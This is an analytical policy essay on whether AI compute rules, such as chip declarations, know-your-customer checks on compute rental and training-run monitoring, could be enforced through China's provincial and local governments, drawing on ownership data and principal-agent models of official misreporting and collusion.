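# Can rules on AI computing power be enforced through China's local governments?

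## What compute rules would require and who would carry them out

Compute is the processing power of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Many proposals for governing advanced AI start with rules on compute. Owners of large computing facilities would report what they have, companies that rent out computing power would identify their customers, and someone would watch for the very large computations that produce the most capable models. Most discussion of such rules concerns national governments and a few big companies. In China, however, provincial, city and county governments would do much of the work, and they own, finance or sought to attract many of the facilities.

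No published study appears to have examined compute rules at the local level in China, and whether the rules would hold up there is mostly untested. The available evidence is a long record of local officials reporting on other things that Beijing wanted counted or stopped (pollution, energy use, economic output, cryptocurrency mining, a banned refrigerant), plus the registers China has begun to build of its computing facilities. How far that record applies to compute depends on exactly what the rules require someone to find out.

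### Why chips

Chips are harder to hide than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy onto a disk. Advanced chips come from very few factories, carry serial numbers, and sit in buildings that need heavy cooling and a large grid connection. To produce a large model, a developer has to run thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. This computation is called a training run, as distinct from later use of the finished model. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP.

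The arithmetic behind the idea is short. If N chips each have a top speed of p operations a second, and the developer gets a fraction u of that speed in practice over t seconds, the run amounts to

C = N × p × u × t

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200's top speed at 16-bit precision, the usual measure for AI work, is about 10^15 operations a second. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation would need about 32,000 of these chips. With servers and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as roughly 37,000 American homes. Their combined top speed is 32 exaflops (an exaflops is 10^18 operations a second), which a Chinese document would often write as 32,000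 petaflops.

A regulator looking for such a site could hardly miss it. But N and p give only the site's capacity, not who used it or for what, so proposals usually combine several duties.

### Three duties, three kinds of fact

A *reporting requirement* obliges owners to declare their facilities, their chips or their large training runs. A hardware declaration lists how many chips of each model a company owns and at what address. An owner can leave chips out or claim chips that never arrived, and the local official who forwards the declaration can change it or pass it on unread. Somebody can detect a false declaration by comparing it with other records. The chip supplier has an invoice, the grid company has connected the site, and a local planning office has usually approved or registered the investment before construction began. Declarations of training runs are weaker evidence, because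 before a run starts its size is only the developer's plan and there is no invoice to check it against.

A *know-your-customer (KYC) requirement*, an idea from banking, would make companies that rent out compute establish who their customers are, which in practice means finding out who controls the company that signs the contract. The provider relies on what the customer shows it, so a front company can fool an honest provider. A provider that wants the business can also choose not to check carefully. Both are easier when a reseller stands between the provider and the customer. A local official who later inspects the provider's file may find it complete and still not learn who the customer really is. California's legislature passed a KYC requirement for large computing clusters in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

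*Training-run monitoring* means checking what the chips are doing in order to detect large training runs. The developer is the first to know about a run, and the facility's operator learns of it soon after from the software that assigns jobs to chips, the traffic between machines and the power they draw. Classic training keeps thousands of chips working in step and constantly exchanging results, whereas serving users consists of many small independent jobs. The difference has become less clear because a good part of modern training consists of having the model generate text and rewarding the better attempts, which looks a lot like ordinary use from outside. A developer can split a run into pieces or label it as something else, and an operator can edit the logs. Local officials could help with the falsification, but they would seldom need to, because few county offices are likely to employ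 anyone who can read the logs.

So how much local officials can check for themselves depends on the duty. They may be better placed than any other outsider to check on a building full of chips, because their office is nearby and issued the permit. When the duty is to report who a customer is or what a computation is for, they mostly pass on what a company has written down. Local dishonesty would do the most damage to reports about buildings, while even an honest local government could send Beijing wrong information about customers and computations.

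### Where to draw the line

Compute rules set a size threshold so that regulators don't have to handle paperwork for every gaming computer. The best-known threshold in force is in California's SB 53, an AI safety law that took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. Developers of frontier models must publish information about them and report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Developers count the operations themselves, and the law doesn't assign any agency to check their counts against the hardware.

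A threshold can apply to a training run, as in California, or to a facility. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and a top speed of 10^20 operations a second (100 exaflops) for a computing cluster at one site. A cluster below the facility threshold could still complete a run above the training threshold. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just under 100 exaflops completes 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The 32,000 chips in the example above could pass the training threshold in three months, with a top speed only a third of the facility threshold. A government that wanted facility reports to cover every 10^26 run would have to set the facility threshold much lower, and would then receive many more reports.

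The training threshold also applies to a run's total computation, which nobody at a single site necessarily sees. Developers already train across several data centres at once. If a Chinese developer spread the example run evenly over four facilities in four provinces, each would hold 8,000 chips and draw about 11 megawatts, and local officials in each province could truthfully report that nothing on their territory came near the threshold. A developer could also avoid notice by using fewer chips for longer, since 8,000 chips at one site reach 10^26 operations in about a year. Only a body that can add up a developer's use across sites and months would notice, and in China that body would have to be above the provincial level.

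DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the V3 model it released in December 2024 on 2,048 chips, using roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 was among the strongest openly available models of its time, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have been about thirty times too high to cover it. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, which pushes regulators toward lower thresholds over time. Lower thresholds cover smaller facilities in more places, and so involve more county and city offices.

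### The ladder from Beijing to the county

The centre, meaning the national leadership and the ministries in Beijing, is the top level of government. Below it are 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland, then about 330 cities and other units of that rank, then more than 2,800 counties and urban districts. A Chinese "city" in this sense usually includes several rural counties. Each level has a government and a Communist Party committee, and the Party secretary outranks the mayor or governor.

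Most ministries have a counterpart office at each lower level of government. For example, the National Data Administration, set up in 2023 to help plan computing infrastructure, among other things, has provincial and city data bureaus beneath it. Each bureau has two superiors. The ministry above sends it policies, forms and what Chinese administrators call professional guidance. The local government pays its staff, and the local Party leadership largely decides who runs it. When the two superiors disagree, the local side has more influence because it controls salaries and appointments. Suppose an official in a city data bureau discovers that a computing centre has declared only half its chips, and that the centre belongs to a company owned by the city. The official has a duty to tell the ministry, but works for the city government, which in effect owns the centre.

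Some agencies, such as customs, answer to their ministry instead of the local government. Statistics is split between the two arrangements, with the National Bureau of Statistics running its own survey teams around the country and local governments running the ordinary local bureaus. The most relevant agencies for compute are probably the provincial communications administrations, which license commercial data-centre operators and answer mainly to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They have less reason than a city government to protect the city's investments, but they also have far fewer people on the ground and depend on local cooperation for much of what they learn.

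The Party committee one level up appoints and evaluates leading officials, so county leaders answer to the city and city leaders to the province. Each year the higher level sets weighted targets. Some count for points, while a few are vetoes, meaning that failing one cancels good results elsewhere. Economic growth long weighed heavily, though scholars dispute how much it mattered for promotion compared with personal connections. In 2013 the Party's personnel department told evaluators to stop ranking officials on growth alone, and environmental and energy targets gained weight over the same period. Leaders often leave their posts after three or four years, before the consequences of a bad investment or a false figure appear.

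The obvious way for the central government to make local governments take compute reporting seriously would be to add it to the targets used to evaluate their officials. But an official's evaluation would then rest partly on a number reported by the official's own subordinates. This arrangement has a poor reputation in China, for reasons that depend on what each official stands to gain.

### Beijing's question and the foreigner's question

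Verifying compliance in China raises two questions with different answers. The first is whether Beijing can find out if owners and local officials inside China are following a rule. The second is whether a foreign government can find this out.

Unlike any foreign government, Beijing can send inspectors without asking permission, dismiss a mayor, and order state-owned grid companies and domestic chip makers to hand over their records. Its difficulty is getting accurate information, since the people closest to the facts may prefer to withhold them. A foreign government has the same difficulty, and must also consider that Beijing might know the truth and conceal it. Even if Beijing had a complete and accurate list of every large computing cluster in the country, Washington would still need some reason to believe that it had received the same list.

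So honest local reporting is necessary but far from sufficient for a foreign verifier who relies on Chinese declarations. A foreign government with other sources, such as satellite images, chip makers' sales records or intelligence, depends less on county officials and might occasionally know about a facility before Beijing does. But satellite images of an undeclared cluster in a western province would not show whether a city had hidden it from Beijing or Beijing had hidden it from the world. Those two offences would call for very different responses under a treaty.

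### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but as of early December 2026 they have no agreed compute rule, so the question of how a foreigner could verify one is hypothetical. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two countries reached an agreement within the week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), they would exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two items but called AI "super intelligence",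 the Trump administration's preferred term.

Nobody has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States also seems to have little interest in anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That is hard to reconcile with allowing foreign inspectors into data centres in either country.

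Compute was also missing from the topics each side suggested for November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) expected talks on how to grade AI risks, which incidents each government must report and how fast, and bringing in more countries. Bessent spoke of sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted.

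Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying both leaders held that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Nine days later, neither government had explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). It is not clear whether officials held the round of the dialogue promised for November. Neither side mentioned one in these accounts of Shenzhen, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay on what the dialogue should cover next, still gave only the September plan for a November round. Trump and Xi are due to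 meet again in Miami in mid-December. The terms announced so far include no limit on compute, no duty to declare chips and no inspections.

The existing restriction is American and one-sided. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. The rental rule works only if providers in third countries can identify their real customers, so Washington already relies on a form of know-your-customer (KYC) checks outside China. Inside China, however, the controls give anyone who owns American chips without a licence a reason to keep them off any list that might reach Washington, even if the owner is willing to let Beijing know.

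## Ownership figures and field reporting: how local China's compute is

A city data bureau that protects the city's own computing centre is a serious problem only if cities own a lot of compute, and nobody publishes how much they own. The ministries publish the size and rough location of the national stock, but researchers have to piece together who owns it from company announcements, procurement records and reporters' visits.

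### How much there is, and where

At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 exaflops of AI compute, according to industry ministry figures in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). That equals about 2.2 million H200s, though the actual number of chips is probably higher because many are slower. By the end of September, the total was 2,592 exaflops, up 146% in a year, according to 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). The ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

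Other central bodies get different totals. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, also gave a figure for the end of June, putting the stock at 2,400 exaflops. The state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), counted more than 2,450 a month later, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Different definitions probably explain most of the variation, but the two June figures differ by 215 exaflops, nearly seven times the speed of the 32,000-chip cluster that could complete a 10^26 run in 90 days. A verifier therefore can't conclude that nothing is missing just because the declared facilities add up to the national total.

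The number of facilities is even less certain. An engineer at the industry ministry's think tank told a conference covered by Reuters that the ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by June 2025. Many of them presumably hold ordinary servers and few or no AI chips. For the largest facilities, *时代的选择，算电协同发展的现实约束与破解之道* (肖, 2026) reports that the ministry counted 42 clusters of 10,000 chips or more at the end of 2025. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the same number from a National Data Administration report. National capacity has grown by more than 60% since then, so there are probably more such clusters now.

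Figures from Jiangsu province give an idea of how much compute data centres below the largest ones have. The province had 284 working data centres at the end of 2025, with 65.5 exaflops of AI compute between them, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That is an average of 0.23 exaflops per centre, or about 230 H200s.

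Officials most often quote the share of compute in the eight national computing hubs, the regions where Beijing wants data centres built under its "East Data, West Computing" programme. CGTN (2026) reported that the hubs held more than 80% of AI compute in March 2026, when a national monitoring platform had connected 72% of the total. Hu's figure for June was nearly 90%. In August 2025, the head of the National Data Administration said the hubs accounted for a little over 60% of new capacity, according to China Daily (2025). That figure isn't directly comparable with the later ones because it covers only new capacity, but the hubs' share seems to be rising.

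The eight hubs are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and four city regions (around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and Chengdu and Chongqing), and they cover parts of 14 of the 31 mainland provinces. Jiashan, a county on Shanghai's border, lies inside one of them. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that the county has opened the first half of a 5-billion-yuan centre with a speed of 15 exaflops, which local officials intend for training new AI models. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has about 120 exaflops, based on figures in 廉 (2026), or between 6% and 8% of the national total depending on the date. The hub share therefore shows that Beijing has had some success in steering construction towards chosen regions, but cities and counties remain involved because a site inside a hub still needs local land, power and permits.

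### Who owns the chips

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), the industry ministry's think tank, describes supply as rather scattered across owners and regions in *智能算力服务研究报告*. But its list of the leading sellers of AI compute has only five names: Alibaba, China Telecom, China Mobile, Huawei and Tencent. It gives no market shares.

Two of the five are telecom carriers. Like China Unicom, the third national carrier, they belong to the central government, which also appoints their leaders, so a mayor has much less hold over them than over a city-owned firm. China Mobile runs clusters of more than 10,000 chips in Hohhot and Harbin. The Harbin cluster runs at 6.93 exaflops and was the largest single cluster of any telecom carrier in the world in 2025, according to the Academy's earlier *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). By September 2026 China Mobile had contracted more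 than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, China Daily reported. That would power about 150 clusters the size of the 32,000-chip example, although the contracted capacity may not all be running.

The carriers' role may soon grow. The NDRC and other agencies are drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on connected AI centres, in which the carriers would be central, according to RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*, which relied on a Bloomberg report. Capacity noted that the sum excludes private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

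S&P Global (2025) found that the large technology firms account for most AI workloads and that their technical requirements rule out most small data-centre operators as suppliers. Alibaba has a cluster design that can grow to 100,000 chips. ByteDance's cloud arm builds data centres in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, some of them with partners, and Baidu has data centres in mid-sized cities such as Yangquan and Yancheng. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan.

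Private lessors such as GDS and VNET complicate any register because they often rent out halls with power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines. One company can then own the building, a second own the chips and a third use them, and the local planning office has normally dealt only with the building's owner.

Local state companies own many sites, but most are small. The AI computing centre in Wuhan, a city of more than ten million people, has 400 petaflops. A Wuxi platform pools 20 centres, a few of them outside the city, with a combined 3,555 petaflops, about half the capacity of China Mobile's Harbin cluster. Reuters searched government procurement documents and found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in such centres in 2024, ten times the 2023 figure. It found another 12.4 billion in the first part of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang. The 200 billion yuan of private money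 in Inner Mongolia alone is about eight times the 2024 state total Reuters found for the whole country, though the two are hard to compare because the private money accumulated over several years and may include pledges.

Nobody seems to have calculated what share of China's compute each type of owner holds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributed about 85% of AI supercomputers worldwide to private owners and around 15% of global AI supercomputer performance to China. Its coverage of China is thin, so the 85% figure is weak evidence about Chinese ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates who holds the leading AI chips, treats Chinese customers as a single group.

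The 42 largest clusters don't show how local China's compute is either. If each were as fast as the one in Harbin, together they would have had about 290 exaflops at the end of 2025, or 18% of the national total. The technology firms' clusters may be much bigger than Harbin's. If they aren't, most of China's AI compute is in sites of a few thousand chips or fewer, many of which could still belong to the same large firms and serve their users.

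The claim that local governments own much of the hardware is weak, at least by capacity, but there is better evidence that they helped finance or attract it. According to Trivium China's *How China's AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency*, the vast majority of data centres take at least some state funds. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) found that the state is typically a minority shareholder in AI companies, and that local governments steer these companies far more with subsidies and tax breaks than with orders.

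### What a city gets out of it

Data centres are expensive, and both the buildings and the machines count as investment in the year a city builds them. Guizhou, a poor south-western province that invested in data centres early, averaged 7.4% annual growth over the past decade. However, its wages grew more slowly than those of almost any other province, and its debt burden is among the heaviest in the country, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). Residents near the sites told the newspaper's reporters about new roads and jobs close to home. Tax revenue is a less certain gain, since local governments attracted the centres with tax breaks, rent reductions and housing support, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

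Cities also try to attract the AI companies that use the compute, mainly with compute vouchers, through which the local government pays part of a company's bill for rented computing power. In *警惕算力招商内卷*, a field report for the state magazine *Liaowang*, 王, 朱 and 陆 (2026) found that the amounts vary widely. One southern city pays up to 10 million yuan per company per year and a provincial capital in the north-east up to 1 million. Some large cities in the Yangtze Delta cover half the bill, and companies can sometimes add a district's voucher to the city's. According to 廉, Hohhot budgets 50 million yuan a year for vouchers and has a 3-billion-yuan industry fund. 张 and 徐 (2026) reported that Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi, has set up a 2-billion-yuan fund and paid out more than half of it, mainly for power and computing infrastructure.

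Much of this comes from cities competing with and copying their neighbours. Officials in the Yangtze Delta told the *Liaowang* reporters that they knew they should build only what local industry needed, but feared that other cities would pull ahead. One manufacturing city with little demand for compute copied the vouchers anyway and could not give all of them away. Some companies open a branch just to collect the subsidy, and an official admitted that it was hard to tell which ones were serious while the city was rushing to sign them up. These are poor conditions for introducing a know-your-customer rule, because the city would have to scrutinise the companies it is trying to attract.

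Local state companies often pay for this. A manager at one said the government wanted cheaper compute than private firms were willing to offer, so the state company had to supply it. The vouchers go to users rather than to the computing centre, whose income covers its running costs but not the depreciation of its chips.

### Beijing's limits and the ways around them

The central government has been trying to slow local data-centre building since early 2025. Reuters reported that the NDRC had begun a national assessment of data centres, tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025, and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A new project would need a signed buyer for its computing power and a minimum rate of use, though Reuters' source gave no thresholds. According to The Strategist, Beijing wants data centres to run at 60% of capacity or more,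 and does not want large new ones in cities where existing ones run below 50%. Xi Jinping asked a meeting of senior officials whether every province had to go into AI, computing power and electric cars, and warned against leaders who invest hastily and leave before the debts appear.

Local governments canceled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Some were canceled before the limits, so worry about returns was probably part of the reason.

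By spring 2026 others had found ways around the rules, according to *Liaowang*. In some places a private company fronts the project, builds part of the centre and leases the rest, and takes on some of the city's work of attracting firms. In others a local state company buys servers and offers local computing power to small businesses, but never formally builds a computing centre. A manager at a state company in eastern China said this avoids "window guidance", the unpublished instructions that regulators pass on informally. It also puts less strain on the company's cash and leaves it with the chips as an asset.

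None of the people in the article admits to lying about capacity, and they described the arrangements openly to a state magazine. But the workarounds would make a register that starts from approved computing centres less reliable, because it would list the private front as the owner and the server purchase would create no new centre to register. A duty to report chips wherever they are located would be harder to avoid in this way.

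Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) describes rumours in July 2026 of new guidance from the NDRC and the industry ministry on what kinds of data centre local governments may build. Chen reported that authorities in Dongguan announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park that month on a barren island at the town of Shatian, and that they want to finish the park by 2030. The Dongguan authorities either expect approval or don't take the guidance very seriously.

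### The order on domestic chips

Beijing has also issued an instruction about the chips themselves, the closest thing to a compute rule that local owners have had to follow. Reuters reported on 5 November 2025 that new data centres with any state funding may use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel their orders, and regulators would decide case by case about the rest. Trivium China reads the instruction as exempting only a small group of private companies that build data centres for their own use. Because most Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, local governments eased the change with subsidies that cut some large centres' power bills by up to half.

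There appears to be no published evidence on whether owners complied with the order. Nobody has released a count of removed chips, a list of inspected sites or the name of anyone punished. There is evidence that domestic chips are spreading, but that could happen whether or not owners obeyed. Chinese makers sold about 30% of the AI chips that went into the market in 2024, up from 15% a year earlier, according to the Academy's 2025 report. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported that the server maker Sugon showed the first Chinese-made 100,000-chip cluster in July 2026. The draft plan for the carriers has a target of 80% domestic technology, according to BTW Media's *China puts telecom carriers into AI compute*.

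The 30% construction threshold is hard to enforce from Beijing because the owner and the local government know better than Beijing how far construction has got. An owner who has already paid for Nvidia chips has an incentive to report a figure above 30%, even if the true one is lower.

### Idle centres

In mid-2025 four sources told Reuters that the new centres ran at around 20% to 30% of capacity. The ministry's figure for June 2026 was 71.4%. Both could be right, because demand surged in between, and the ministry's figure averages all kinds of computing facilities, while Reuters' sources were describing a building boom led by local governments. S&P Global had already found rates of 70% or more around Beijing and Shanghai in 2025. But the 71.4% could also be inflated, since the central government now makes permission to build depend partly on the rate of use, and no outsider has checked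 the figure.

Some centres were still short of customers in 2026. In one place, *Liaowang* found local demand for less than a third of a large new computing centre's capacity. The Academy singled out centres led by local governments and local state companies as most needing to become more useful. It also listed successes, such as a county-level centre in Lichuan that was more than 80% full within three months. The underused centres are the worrying ones for compute rules, because an owner who can't cover depreciation will be tempted not to ask a paying customer many questions.

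### Which sites could host a large run

According to the Academy, training a large foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips with a speed measured in exaflops, while a local centre of about a hundred petaflops is enough to adapt a finished model or serve users. The sites in this section support this. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that a single run uses the whole capacity, that the published speeds are at 16-bit precision, and that the developer gets 40% of those speeds in practice.

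| Site | Exaflops | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for a run the size of DeepSeek V3 (3 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan's AI computing centre | 0.4 | 20 years | 7 months |
| All 20 centres on the Wuxi platform | 3.6 | 2.2 years | 24 days |
| China Mobile's Harbin cluster | 6.9 | 14 months | 13 days |
| Jiashan county's centre, first phase | 15 | 6 months | 6 days |

For a threshold of 10^26, the many small local centres hardly matter, and a regulator could start with a few dozen large clusters. Many of these belong to carriers and technology firms that the central government can call to a meeting in Beijing without going through a mayor. Even these firms don't yet use all the computing power they could. Li Bin of Sugon told the China Securities Journal (2026) that no model could yet run on 100,000 chips, and that leading Chinese developers had completed full training on Sugon's cluster at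 the 10,000-chip scale. Jiashan complicates this approach because it shows that a county can host one of these large clusters.

A developer could try to join many small centres into one large one. China Unicom has trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart at more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster, and China Mobile reached 98% in a similar test. But the carriers ran these tests themselves. A developer doing the same with 20 city-owned centres would need fast links between them, and the carriers would notice those links. Many local centres also mix Nvidia and Huawei chips, which are hard to combine in one job.

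Smaller computing centres start to matter if regulators lower the threshold. A rule strict enough to cover a future model like DeepSeek-V3 would have to cover many of the centres that city governments own, subsidise and struggle to fill.

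## Theory: why local officials misreport, and in which direction

Officials in a city that can't fill its computing centre have a reason to enforce the rules on it leniently. Whether they would go as far as sending Beijing false reports depends on what they would lose by telling the truth and how likely Beijing is to learn it some other way. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal sets a task for an agent that has its own interests and information. Political scientists have come to similar conclusions from interviews in Chinese townships and ministries, mostly about birth control, taxes and dams.

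### When hiding pays

Suppose a data-centre operator gains b by leaving a cluster off an official register and loses F if Beijing finds out. If p is the chance of detection, the operator does better to comply when

pF ≥ b

Beijing may find the cluster without local help, for example from grid records, with probability c. If it doesn't, local officials report the cluster with probability r. Together,

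p = c + (1 − c)r

Whether the operator hides the cluster can depend on r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 100, F is 500 and c is 0.1. If local officials report half of what Beijing misses (r = 0.5), p is 0.55 and the expected penalty is 275, which is more than b, so the operator doesn't hide the cluster. If they report nothing (r = 0), p drops to 0.1 and the expected penalty to 50, so the operator hides it.

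Compliance needs a p of only 0.2, which takes an r of about 0.11. Local officials could therefore keep quiet about eight cases in nine without tempting anyone to cheat, provided operators can't tell in advance which cases the officials will report. But an operator who knows that the local officials will keep quiet faces an r of zero, whatever the national average. A computing centre that belongs to the city is probably in that position.

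With r at zero, Beijing could still get compliance by raising the fine F to 1,000 or c to 0.2. Heavy fines are awkward when the offender is a local state company, because the city loses the money and may have to rescue the firm. Raising c looks better, and in this model local honesty no longer affects compliance once c reaches b/F.

The model treats r as a given, though, when in reality officials decide whether to report.

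### What officials are rewarded for

An official has many tasks, and superiors can measure only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyze what happens when rewards depend on the measurable ones. Their opening example is a dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested material and neglect encouraging curiosity and teaching writing.

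In a simple version of the model, an agent divides effort between two tasks and cares only about the total effort. The reward is

β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed wage, x₁ and x₂ are noisy measures of the effort spent on each task, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards per unit. An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so the agent spends it wherever α is higher, and works on both only if the two are equal. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is in effect zero, and any strong reward for the first pulls effort away from the second. The principal may then do best to pay a fixed wage and reward neither.

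In enforcing compute rules, the measurable task is counting chips, and the hard-to-measure one is judging whether an operator really knows who its customers are. If a city data bureau earned points for complete chip declarations, its staff would have less time for customer files. Holmstrom and Milgrom found two ways to ease this problem without better measurement. A principal can give the measurable and unmeasurable work to different people, which here might mean leaving chip counts to the cities and customer checks to another agency. It can also restrict the activities that compete for the agent's attention. Beijing's ban on local governments joining small computing projects does this to a small extent, although its purpose was to prevent waste.

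Their model is mainly about neglect, and misreporting goes beyond neglect. But in a footnote they mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 after giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

Chinese local leaders are usually thought to be rewarded most for economic growth. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) found that top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted and less likely to be removed when economic performance was stronger. If local leaders are rewarded this way, an official who closes or exposes a profitable data centre harms their own career prospects.

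Later work on cities casts doubt on this. Landry, in *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China*, followed the mayors of all prefecture-level cities between 1990 and 2000 and found that economic performance had little substantive effect on whether they were promoted or demoted. Wiebe (2021), in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, found no correlation between growth and promotion among city leaders. He then repeated the main studies that had reported a correlation, and concluded that their results came from data errors or disappeared under reasonable changes to the method. Neither study tests Li and Zhou's provincial data, but the land, permits and vouchers for computing centres come largely from cities and counties, so the city-level results matter more here.

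There is still reason to expect leniency even if officials aren't promoted for economic growth. Wiebe points to another possible motive. A 1994 tax reform moved revenue to Beijing and left local governments looking for ways to replace it. A mayor who wants revenue, or who doesn't want an expensive building to stand empty, has much the same reason to protect a data centre as one who wants a promotion.

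Local officials also learn which instructions they can ignore. *Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) reports that officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but disregarded harder-to-measure rules against taking too much from villagers or coercing them. The pattern grew out of how the Party manages its officials. County leaders answer to the city, so Beijing's wishes matter to them mostly to the extent that the city passes them on.

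A superior can count the declarations filed for a compute register, but that count doesn't show which declarations are missing. Checking whether the reporting is honest requires a second source. A compute register therefore doesn't fully belong with taxes and cremation, even though chips are easy to count.

### Why the supervisor joins in

So far this section has treated the local official as only busy or indifferent. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modeled active collusion in an organization with three parties: a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. A supervisor who finds information that would damage the agent can suppress it, and the agent will pay for that silence up to the amount that exposure would cost.

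In the example above, an operator who is already hiding a cluster faces a certain loss of 500 if the local official reports it and an expected loss of 50 if the official keeps quiet. The operator would therefore pay up to 450 for the official's silence. To outbid the operator, Beijing would have to promise the official more than nine-tenths of the fine. Where the city owns the computing centre, the operator doesn't need to offer a bribe, because the supervisor already shares in the profit.

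The sociologist Zhou Xueguang applied the three-party model to the Chinese bureaucracy in *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China* (2010). The agent might be a township, the supervisor the county above it, and the principal any higher level. An official told him about a provincial team's inspection of family planning. The team didn't announce which village it would visit, so officials along the way phoned ahead with its number plate and route. Village cadres watched the roads from early morning, and when they saw the team coming, the village moved away the babies born in violation of the policy.

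Zhou argues that local governments often collude openly inside the formal hierarchy, with the knowledge of policymakers in Beijing, whereas companies that fix prices have to hide it from regulators who might punish them. One reason is that the same officials help their subordinates prepare for inspections and also inspect them. A county family-planning bureau, for example, helps its townships prepare for a provincial inspection and soon afterwards carries out its own. Another reason is that national policies fit some places badly, so superiors have to allow some flexibility, and they can't easily permit the useful kind while forbidding the rest.

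Zhou argues that stronger incentives can make collusion worse. Family planning policy used both a veto target and joint responsibility, under which higher authorities punished supervising officials along with the official at fault. Joint responsibility was supposed to make supervisors more watchful, but it also gave them a reason to hide what had gone wrong.

A small extension of the enforcement model shows how this can happen. Let s be what a local official loses if the hidden cluster closes, J the punishment for having let it exist, and G an extra punishment for covering it up. Reporting the cluster costs the official s + J for certain. Keeping quiet costs s + J + G, but only with probability c, if Beijing finds out alone. The official reports when

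cG ≥ (1 − c)(s + J)

If c stays at 0.1 and s is 40, G has to be at least 360 without joint responsibility (J = 0). If joint responsibility adds a J of 60, G has to be at least 900, so the tougher regime makes silence more attractive. With c at 0.5, a G of 100 would be enough even with joint responsibility. Independent detection therefore catches some operators directly and also makes local officials more willing to report the others.

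Joint responsibility still gives officials a reason to stop a violation before it starts. It works badly once a violation exists, or when nobody could have met the target. One township official told Zhou that the township "found" two or three birth violations a year. The fines, 200,000 to 300,000 yuan in all, paid the temporary staff who enforced the policy, so the township needed to find some violations, but too many would have triggered the veto.

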